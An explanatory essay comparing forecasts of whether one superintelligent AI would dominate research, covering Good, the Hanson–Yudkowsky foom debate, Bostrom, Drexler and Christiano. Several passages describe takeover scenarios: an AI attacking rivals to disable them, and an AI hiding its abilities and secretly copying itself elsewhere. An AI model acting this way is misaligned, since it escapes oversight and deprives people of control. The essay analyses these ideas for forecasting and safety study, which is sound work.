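# Would One Superintelligence Do the World's Science? Fast-Takeoff and Multipolar Forecasts Compared

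## The claim that one AI system would do the world's science

Millions of people do science today, in universities, companies and state laboratories that compete and read one another's papers. Some forecasters expect that the first artificial intelligence (AI) system able to improve its own design will soon become so much more capable than any rival that it carries out most later research alone. Others also expect machines to take over much of research, but think the ability will spread over many firms, states and laboratories, with none far ahead for long.

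The idea of a machine that improves itself and then takes over research owes much to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would do it better than people can. Its successor would be a better designer still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

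The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a machine of ordinary human ability is close to an ultraintelligent one; Good thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would be enough to get from one to the other. The second, which he did not defend, is that each round of redesign stays quick and affordable.

Good also gave dates, and they were wrong. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. Three years later he named 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, read the 1959 guess as a forecast of an intelligence explosion within a few decades. The missed dates are evidence against Good's sense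 of timing, but they do not settle what would happen once such a machine existed.

Good described his expectations for science most plainly in the two earlier pieces. In 1959 he wrote that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described medicine making giant strides every month while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Neither piece, though, describes one machine outrunning all the others. The 1959 lecture predicts a very short transition from no very good machine to "a great many exceedingly good ones". In the 1962 essay, the machines communicate so closely that whether there is one or several becomes a matter of definition. Good wanted there to be only one in the end, under the United Nations, because he feared that several might come into conflict. If the first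 two appeared in America and Russia, he presumed that they would decide to connect themselves together and so merge into one.

The 1965 argument, if it works, shows that machines overtake people. The claim that one machine also overtakes the other machines needs a separate argument.

### Four claims in one scenario

For one AI system to do the world's science, four things have to be true:

1. One project gets ahead of all the others.
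2. Its lead lasts, or grows.
3. Its system can turn thought into results without the rest of the world.
4. The results, and access to the system, stay with its owner.

A superintelligence could be enormously valuable without one project getting ahead of the others, and a project could get ahead without keeping its lead. I. J. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what one economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes to be worth to the world, though Good allowed that the machine's value might be negative. A machine that valuable is likely to attract more than one project, and several may succeed at about the same time. A project that does get ahead may lose its lead within weeks if rivals hire its staff, steal its files or work out the same idea from the same published papers.

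A lead can also last for years and yield little science. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait for the reaction to finish, and somebody has to supply it with reagents, instruments, chips and electricity. One of the editors of the 1962 volume made a related objection in a note printed under Good's essay. The editor wrote that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress, and that human scientists might have an advantage in some areas because they can draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which is a weak example today, but the objection about intractable problems does not depend on it.

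The owner of an unmatched system may publish its findings, for credit or for the public good, or sell access to anyone who pays. One system would then do the world's science only in the sense that one company might make all the world's telescopes while thousands of astronomers chose where to point them.

If a forecaster gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole scenario has a 24 percent chance. This calculation is a useful check on vivid stories, but a machine able to redesign itself in days would make several of the claims more likely at once. Someone who expects such a machine could reasonably put each figure much higher.

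### Takeoff, lead and diffusion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. Usage varies considerably, however. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects the competing definitions under a general one broad enough to cover almost any change in the world that comes with powerful AI.

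In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or project is far ahead of all others. In a multipolar outcome, several of comparable strength coexist. The terms refer to the number of leading systems or projects, not to how capable they become. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on which outcome is safer, assumes that in both cases the surviving systems reach superintelligence, meaning ability far above human level.

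"Singleton" is a stronger word, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. That agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thought a singleton plausible if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI, which he later called a "decisive strategic advantage", and used it to stop others from catching up. He also stressed that a singleton can contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own goals. Thousands of separate laboratories might therefore do the science under a single world government. It is also possible that one AI system would dominate research while the world still had many governments.

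Even the phrase "one system" is ambiguous, as Good noticed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would consist of a great many copies of one model. It could be counted as many systems because there are many copies, or as one because they have a single owner. The owner matters more to the question of who does the world's science, because the owner can decide what the copies work on.

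A fast takeoff could produce many AI systems rather than one, but speed and concentration are easily confused because the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom," involves a single machine. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* summarizes it as a single intelligence shooting ahead, whereas the economist Robin Hanson expects a whole population of them. Good's 1959 forecast describes a short transition that ends with a great many machines. Hanson also separates speed from concentration. In a passage quoted on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he disputes that one system could outgrow everything else, but not that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's.

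There are also examples of the slow combinations. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares stories in which AI systems end up making the most consequential decisions, and a companion post, *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, names the seven scenarios. "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage" is slow and concentrated, because AI improves over years but one project still stays far enough ahead to dominate. In "Production Web", which is slow and spread out, many companies gradually hand their work and decisions to machines.

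Speed alone does not settle whether research ability becomes concentrated in one project, because faster progress can make a lead matter much more or nearly eliminate it, depending on how soon others obtain whatever makes the leader fast. A lead is the calendar time between the first actor reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. Suppose some measure of research ability doubles every twelve months and one project is three months ahead. On any given day, it is about 1.2 times as able as its rival (2^(3/12)). Now suppose AI speeds up AI research until ability doubles every month. If the rival gets the same boost only when it reaches the same stage by its own efforts, it stays three months behind, and the leader eventually becomes eight times as able (2^3). If both get the boost on the same day, perhaps because the leader sells its system to everyone, the ratio stays at 1.2 and the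 lead shrinks to about a week.

The spread of a capability is called diffusion, and people use the word for two processes. One is diffusion to rival developers, who learn to build the capability themselves, which ends the first developer's lead. The other is diffusion to users, the people and firms who use the capability but can't build it. A developer can stay years ahead of its rivals while half the world's laboratories use its product, or lose its lead in a month before any laboratory has changed how it works.

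*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society for much the same reason, and lists the speed of takeoff and the speed of diffusion as separate points of dispute. (Language models did the primary drafting of the report, for the research organisation RAND, under human direction.) It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap is probably due to the wording of the questions, since framing alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. Most of the gap remains, which suggests that many AI researchers expected the use of AI to trail far behind its abilities.

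### Who builds it, who runs it, who directs it

"Concentrated" is also ambiguous. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed asking how concentrated or distributed takeoff will be, rather than whether it will be fast or slow. His spectrum runs from takeoff inside one organisation in one country to takeoff distributed over many organisations and countries. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an essay written in response, splits this spectrum into three.

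Concentration in development means that a few actors produce most of the leading models; one measure is their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Concentration in provision means that a few companies run the models and offer them to users. The two need not go together, since a lone developer could license its model to hundreds of competing hosts. Concentration of control depends on who decides what the systems do, and could range from every major system obeying a single head of state to billions of users setting their own tasks or billions of AI agents pursuing separate aims. When it appeared, the essay reported clear signs of concentration in development and moderately strong signs in provision, with control still spread among many users.

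One reader objected that these are linked, because whoever develops the models or owns the machines can cut everyone else off and should be expected to do so during a takeoff. Users would keep control only as long as the owner let them. The essayist replied that Amazon has the final say over the computers in its cloud business, but it depends on customers' payments and could not use all those machines itself, so it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and laws could protect people who rent AI as they protect bank depositors. The essayist conceded that outsiders may misjudge who is really in control, and that a government could turn out to have held the power all along because it could nationalise the companies.

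The essayist's answer holds as long as customers pay more for the machines' time than the owner could gain by using that time itself, which may stop being true during a takeoff. If a day of computing spent on the owner's own research brings the next model closer, the owner has a reason to turn customers away, or to rent them an older model and keep the newest in-house. An owner can forgo revenue for a few weeks, but over several years it needs customers to cover the cost of chips and electricity. The objection is therefore strongest in a fast takeoff, while a slow one leaves more room for users to keep choosing the questions.

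Scientific findings can also be hoarded or shared. Once a proof is published, any mathematician can use it, regardless of who owns the machine that found it, while the owner of a manufacturing process may keep it secret for decades.

Forecasts and historical cases can be compared by how long the lead lasted, what ended it, and how much the leader could do before it ended. How much the leader could do depends on the field as much as on the machine. Three months might be plenty for a sufficiently fast AI mathematician, but a new drug would still be in clinical trials when rivals caught up.

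## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether one project could outrun the world

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a self-improving AI would leave every rival behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate they held on the subject in 2011.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to change the world very quickly, but they disagreed, mainly about whether the growth would happen across a whole economy of machines or inside one project. Hanson thought people might well learn to copy human brains into software first, and the world economy could then double every year or even every month. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility that a machine would improve its own design and, in Haggstrom's (2013) summary, become able to take over the world within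 weeks or even hours.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local jump

Yudkowsky's argument distinguishes between designs and the process that produces them. Natural selection designed cats and butterflies, but they did nothing to make natural selection work better. People later designed ploughs and computers, but human brains stayed much the same. A few inventions did speed up the design process, such as sexual reproduction in biology and writing and science among people, and Yudkowsky thought these rare cases opened new epochs. If an AI can rewrite its own code, every improvement could also make it a better designer.

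He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the labourer covers the same distance every minute (dx/dt = c, where x is the distance covered so far). If the speed instead rises in proportion to x (dx/dt = ax), the distance doubles at regular intervals. This growth can still be slow if a is small, so the argument needs a further claim about how much each improvement helps with the next.

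*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report written after the debate, treats that as the central open question. It borrows k from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a uranium pile produces. For AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k stays at 0.5, each round of improvement is half the size of the one before, and all the rounds together never add up to more than twice the first. With k at 1.1, each round is a tenth larger than the last, so the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as large as the first.

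The time each round takes matters as much as k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. Without this delay, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's AI resembles the faster reaction, because it can rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other people's computers, before anyone has to build a chip factory.

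His evidence that k could be well above 1 comes partly from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better. Yudkowsky admits this version of the argument is heavily oversimplified. The evidence is also about blind selection acting on brains, so engineers who have used up the easy ideas might still find software harder and harder to improve.

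The two also disagreed about how much remained to be discovered. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that reviews the book for testable predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that about ten insights were missing, or perhaps only one or two important ones. He also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. If those estimates were right, a small team in a basement could plausibly reach superintelligence before anyone else noticed.

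None of this would put one project far ahead if its improvements spread to the others. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself. The country that knows most does not keep pulling further ahead, as it should if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because genes for better brains could not cross from one species to the other. Much of the dispute is about whether advances in AI spread between projects, as industrial know-how does between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

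Yudkowsky expected each project's advances to stay within that project. AI researchers in 2008 used many incompatible designs, and he found it hard to imagine any two of their AIs trading what they had learned. Even two AIs of the same design that saw an apple for the first time would form their ideas about it in what amounted to different languages. Leading projects might also keep their research secret. The 2013 report describes a leader whose nearest competitor is only seven days behind. If the leader's abilities rise sharply towards the end of its takeoff, a seven-day lead becomes large enough for it to shut the competitor down.

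He took the argument to an extreme that he did not find plausible. If one simple trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, nobody else would find it within those five seconds. The finder would also have no reason to sell it, because keeping it secret for five seconds would be worth more than any price.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson asked what an investor would make of UberTool, an imagined company that improves a set of tools which in turn help to improve one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps its progress secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and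 dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made Engelbart's project succeed. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In the 2011 rematch, he similarly argued that if you improved the design of some people's brains and left those people in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them by using the knowledge that society has built up. An AI starting out in a basement would be in much the same position, although the comparison is weaker for a machine that can read a whole library.

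He also drew on history. One form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors on the early Earth. The spread of farming and industry was much less one-sided, mainly, Hanson argued, because information leaked between competitors, which happens more easily when they share standards. He thought AI designs differed so much in 2008 because the field was young. New technologies tend to start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few, after which copying becomes easier.

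Yudkowsky broadly accepted Hanson's list of conditions that help one competitor beat the rest by a wide margin, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He added another condition, how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. For Yudkowsky, this feedback separated Engelbart from the first humans, because building a better computer mouse did not improve the brains of Engelbart's team.

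Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory fitted the past badly. If changes to the designer drive the great accelerations, writing should have helped bring about farming, but few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for their crops. Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. In his view, farming mattered because it fed more people, some of whom eventually had time to invent writing. Hanson also pointed out that an AI able to change its own design might not know which changes would help.

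Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a historical example that matched the event they were debating. Engelbart's failure shows that excellent tools are not enough for one project to outrun the world, but his tools never replaced the people who made them. Yudkowsky had no example of anything that had completely rewritten itself.

The disagreement affects what people should do now. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. That advice makes sense only if takeoff is slow enough for people to learn from it.

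### The length of the takeoff and the gap between competitors

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the dispute as a question of how long a takeoff lasts compared with how far the leader is ahead of the next project. If the takeoff lasts only days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, possibly with none far ahead. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome.

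To estimate the usual gap between a leader and its closest rival, Bostrom looked at technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their first atomic bombs were about four years apart, their first hydrogen bombs nine months, their first satellites four months and their first human spaceflights less than a month. The Soviet Union took about five years to match American missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. Gaps of a few months to a few years therefore look normal.

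Suppose the gap between the leader and its rival is six months, and a takeoff multiplies a system's research ability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate. When the leader finishes, its research ability is 1,000^(gap ÷ takeoff length) times its rival's, or 1,000 times if the rival has not yet started.

| Length of takeoff | Rival's position when the leader finishes | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
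|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Almost six months from starting | 1,000 times |
| 8 months | 2 months in | About 180 times |
| 5 years | 4½ years in | About twice |

On these assumptions, the eight-month takeoff gives the leader nearly as large an advantage as the five-day one, because a rival a quarter of the way through has made only a tiny part of the total gain. But the gap between the projects matters as much as the length of the takeoff. If the rival trailed by 23 days, the time between the first Soviet and American human spaceflights, an eight-month takeoff would leave the leader only about twice as capable.

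The length of the takeoff is in dispute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a gradual one, and Yudkowsky (2021) objected to his framing of it. The gap between projects may also change during the takeoff. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes several ways rivals could catch up with a project that tries to keep its methods secret. The project may earn most by renting out its AI, and a rival with money could then use it to build its own. Methods may leak, and a rival who knows that something works can often reproduce it faster than the leader can make the next advance. Beyond a certain point, research may also cost more than it earns, which gives rivals time to catch up.

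The leader could still break away by putting all its AI's effort into self-improvement, if it could do without the income and the returns on its research held up.

### Whether the leader would attack, bargain or wait

A project far ahead of the others might not try to remove them. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, but its holder still has to use it. Governments hold back from conquest partly because they can't be sure of winning and may face dissent among their own people. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine would have fewer such reasons to hold back.

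The polarity problem is the question of how likely it is that a single power-seeking AI ends up in control, given that at least one exists. In a simple model of the problem, the first AI to complete its takeoff at once begins to plan an attack that would permanently disable all others. The second AI begins work on a defence as soon as its own takeoff is complete. Only the first survives if

A < L + D,

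where A is the time the attack takes, L is the second AI's lag behind the first, and D is the time the defence takes. If A is 30 days, D is 20 and L is 5, the defence is ready on day 25 and both systems survive. With a lag of 15 days the defence is ready on day 35, which is too late. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however small its lead.

This inequality does not include the length of the takeoff, which seems to contradict Bostrom. The length drops out because, in the model, both AIs' takeoffs last equally long and neither AI can attack until its own is complete. In practice, takeoff length would probably affect A and D. A rival half as able as the leader has a fair chance of defending itself in time, while one with a thousandth of the leader's ability has almost none.

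The second AI could also attack, but its attack time plus its lag must be less than the leader's defence time (A + L < D). A rival three days behind, with an attack that takes five days, would beat a leader whose defence takes ten, if the leader had not already attacked. Hoffman notes that a weaker AI specialising in conflict might defeat a much stronger one that had put few resources into defence.

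An AI that conquers another can also lose more than it gains. The victim may sabotage its own hardware, other AIs may band together to punish the attacker, and the attacker loses a trading partner. Two AIs might therefore prefer to merge. In one of Hoffman's examples, the weaker AI controls 30 percent of the pair's resources, and the stronger one rewrites its own goals to include spending up to that share on the weaker one's. I. J. Good had expected American and Russian machines to merge in a similar way. Such a merger would produce a single decision-maker without a war, though many separate systems might still do research under it.

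Waiting gives rivals time to build defences, and so favours several systems. It would suit a leader that gains more from trade than from conquest. Hoffman, however, assumes that a singleton is permanent once it exists, and that a world of several powers can become a singleton at any time. If so, the odds of ending up with one system rise over time. Permanence is a strong assumption because no empire has lasted forever, although an AI system, unlike an emperor, could copy itself.

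All of this assumes that AI systems seek power for themselves. If companies and governments still control them, the number of systems that survive depends much more on law, espionage and ordinary war.

### Which predictions held up

Hanson and Yudkowsky made some forecasts that anyone could check within fifteen years, though neither set out to. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the main ones and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better.

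| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
| Could AI projects easily exchange what their systems had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
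| Would an improvement in one project help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Would AI need the stock of human knowledge? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |

Hanson's three wins bear directly on whether one project would outrun the rest, while Yudkowsky's two have little to do with it. Readers of the essay disputed all three of Hanson's wins.

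Most leading AI systems now use the same neural network design, the transformer, for text, images and speech, so a better transformer helps nearly everyone. Some readers objected that Yudkowsky's point was instead about whether one AI can pass on what it has learned to another. Developers mostly train each new large model from scratch, and one reader thought direct exchange between two language models was nearly impossible. Others replied that researchers can average two models that share their early training, attach an image model to a language model, or train one model on the outputs of another (distillation).

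This disagreement hardly matters to a rival trying to catch up, because published designs and distillation both narrow the gap whether or not the machines can share their ideas about an apple. But much of the sharing that supports Hanson's view happened because laboratories published their methods, and Yudkowsky's local scenario assumes that the leading projects stop publishing them. OpenAI had already withheld the design of GPT-4, then its leading model, when the essay appeared.

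By 2013, Yudkowsky had partly conceded the argument about sharing. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers could use one another's improvements. This, together with Hanson's argument about converging designs, persuaded him that a distributed takeoff was at least conceivable. He still leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement.

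Hanson's win on computing power is more secure, though one reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that a lack of researchers' time had slowed progress more than a lack of computing power, which would favour Yudkowsky. A second reader estimated that algorithms became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computation used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another reader doubted that the 44-fold gain reflected any general improvement in algorithms. If so, Hanson's case is stronger still. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that many of the interesting results had come from spending on computation, to a greater degree than in 2008. He attributed this to the limits of the researchers rather than anything basic about computer science.

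The need for so much computing power makes it less likely that a team in a basement could outrun the world, but it doesn't clearly make a world of many competitors more likely. Only a few companies and governments can pay for the largest training runs, and a small number of leading projects is one of the conditions in Yudkowsky's local scenario. So far, though, those companies have sold their systems' output widely, which another reader counted as an obvious point for Hanson.

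The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said that this looked much more like his hypothesis than Hanson's. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could advance quickly. Large language models are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, and they start from an enormous body of human writing, as Hanson would have expected. Developers have since added more training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method.

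Yudkowsky also claimed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had done more with a simpler design than even he had argued for in the debate. The essay's author searched the book for a clear prediction to that effect and couldn't find one.

These results are weak evidence about k. People designed and trained these systems, so we can't infer from their history how much each improvement will yield once AI does most of the designing. AlphaGo Zero improved very quickly by playing against itself, without redesigning itself, but Go has fixed rules and every game ends with a clear winner. If k is well above 1 and each round of AI research takes only hours, a lead of a few days could be enough for one project to outrun the others, even though Hanson has the better record on the smaller questions. If k is only slightly above 1, or each round has to wait for new chips, competitors will have time to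 hire the leader's staff and copy its methods.

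## Drexler's AI services and Christiano's gradual takeoff

Like Robin Hanson, K. Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano expected many actors to share in the growth of AI, and they based their arguments on how people develop it. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, looked at what AI developers produce. Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, asked what the world would look like just before anyone had a superintelligence.

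### Research as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. He expected it to grow out of developers' existing practice of building systems for particular jobs, such as translating a document or recognising a face. He called such a system a service, meaning that it delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, is finished once it returns the translated page. He used the term "comprehensive AI services" for a stage at which such services can together do practically any task people want done, including developing new services.

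In Drexler's account, the development of new services takes the place of a self-improving machine. AI research consists of many smaller tasks, such as cleaning data, proposing a design for a model, training it and working out why it fails. As developers automate these tasks, their tools help them build better tools, and the cycle can speed up until people do very little of the work. I. J. Good's machine designs the successor that replaces it, whereas a system in Drexler's account that finds a better training method can stay unchanged while the method goes into another product, perhaps another company's. The cycle resembles UberTool, Hanson's imagined company whose tools improve one another, except that a whole industry owns and trades the tools.

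Suppose a small company wants a battery electrolyte that still works at minus 40 degrees. Its chemists write down the requirements and a budget. A search service looks through papers and patents for what people have already tried. Three design services from different suppliers each propose 200 mixtures, and a simulation service estimates how well each one conducts. Another service, built only to find faults, throws out the ones likely to catch fire. The chemists pick 20 of the rest and send them to an automated laboratory, where the tests take as long as the chemistry requires.

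The simulations may be poor at predicting when a mixture will freeze. The company then orders a new predictor from a service that builds other services. That service collects measurements, trains several models, tests them on held-back data and delivers the best one. The next customer with a freezing problem can buy the same predictor. No system in this chain is trying to make a better battery, because that goal belongs to the chemists, and the work ends when they stop paying.

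Drexler argued that people could supervise such a process without slowing it much, since they would choose the aims and judge the results rather than approve every step. He accepted that somebody might still assemble services into an agent with long-range goals, but he thought the world could withstand it because it would already have services of comparable ability, some of them devoted to security.

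### Why a slightly worse system should come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that we should expect slightly weaker systems before the first AI that is overwhelmingly better than people at research. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to make, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will make it first. Christiano thought these weaker systems would make the economy grow almost as fast as the overwhelmingly better one would, and would give their owners almost as much military power.

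If so, by the time any project starts its takeoff, weaker systems will already have made money, that money will have drawn investors to rival projects, and other companies and governments will own machines that are nearly as good. The project with the best system would then find it very hard to dominate everyone else.

The name "slow takeoff" is slightly misleading, because in Christiano's account AI transforms the world before superintelligence arrives rather than after. He described the slow view as one in which AI has a larger impact, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of a long exchange over the essay, Yudkowsky called that wording disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further from today.

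Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing about 3 percent a year, while a four-year doubling requires about 19 percent.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be very quick. If successive doublings take eight years, four, two and one, the whole sequence lasts 15 years, and output grows eightfold in the last seven. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The essay compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which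 is continuous but very steep.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that summarises the dispute.

### Yudkowsky's counter-examples

Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until, in his words, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of the economy would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as that one-year doubling.

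Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system has predecessors, but objected that a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology may have almost none of the effect. An hour before the Chicago nuclear pile first sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in how well computers played. Yudkowsky also asked which cryptocurrency had used 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth of its transactions.

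Some of these examples fall outside Christiano's claim, which covers things that many people are trying to make and that remain useful when slightly worse. Few people were working on powered flight in 1903, and nobody would pay for an aeroplane that couldn't quite take off. AlphaGo is a better example for Yudkowsky because programmers had worked on Go for decades, but a slightly better Go program was worth very little before DeepMind invested heavily in the problem. AI research today is crowded and well funded, which makes it more like the cases Christiano had in mind. We don't yet know whether a slightly worse artificial researcher would be nearly as useful as a better one or hardly useful at all.

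Yudkowsky gave further reasons why weaker systems might leave little trace in the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if testing and approval take up nearly all the time. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology worked. An AI with hostile aims might also hide what it could do. If it could conceal only 95 percent of its actions, it would lie low, because the other 5 percent would give it away. It would act only when sure of concealing everything, so its visible effects could arrive all at once even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

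*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the same difficulty with an imaginary machine whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

Much of the exchange was about chimpanzees. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. That second step took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. An equal share of the history of AI since the 1950s would be about one year, too short for a four-year doubling, though the essay calls this comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

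Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it may have missed easy improvements in those abilities. He compared this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies care intensely about usefulness, so they should find such easy improvements early, which leaves fewer to arrive together.

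Yudkowsky granted that people were already trying to make AI general, whereas evolution had not selected apes for generality. But he argued that a fairly small number of genetic changes had opened up a huge range of new abilities, so designs exist in which small changes have such large effects, and an AI project might come across one. The essay concludes that Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. That seems right, but it only removes one reason to expect a jump in AI and does not rule one out.

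Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that past growth rates reflect the speed of human thought and should not hold once machines do the thinking. At a million times human speed, all the thinking between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing would fit into 20.9 hours. The thinking behind a chip improvement would take about 47 seconds instead of 18 months, though progress would then be limited by factories and experiments. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. He also expected runaway growth, but after a visible build-up.

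However, people outside the project might never see the mediocre stage. In one scenario Yudkowsky offered as an illustration, DeepMind uses an AI internally to help with a dozen experiments. The next version works on its own design, and the company gives it ten times as much computing power. A later version hides its abilities and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Every version has a slightly weaker predecessor, as Christiano's argument requires, but DeepMind owns them all and has never sold any.

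### Christiano in 2026

By 2026 Christiano expected everything to happen much sooner. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military.

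In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Patel's summary of an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano*, had listed Christiano's "relatively modest timelines" for extremely powerful AI as 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the most obvious way he had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

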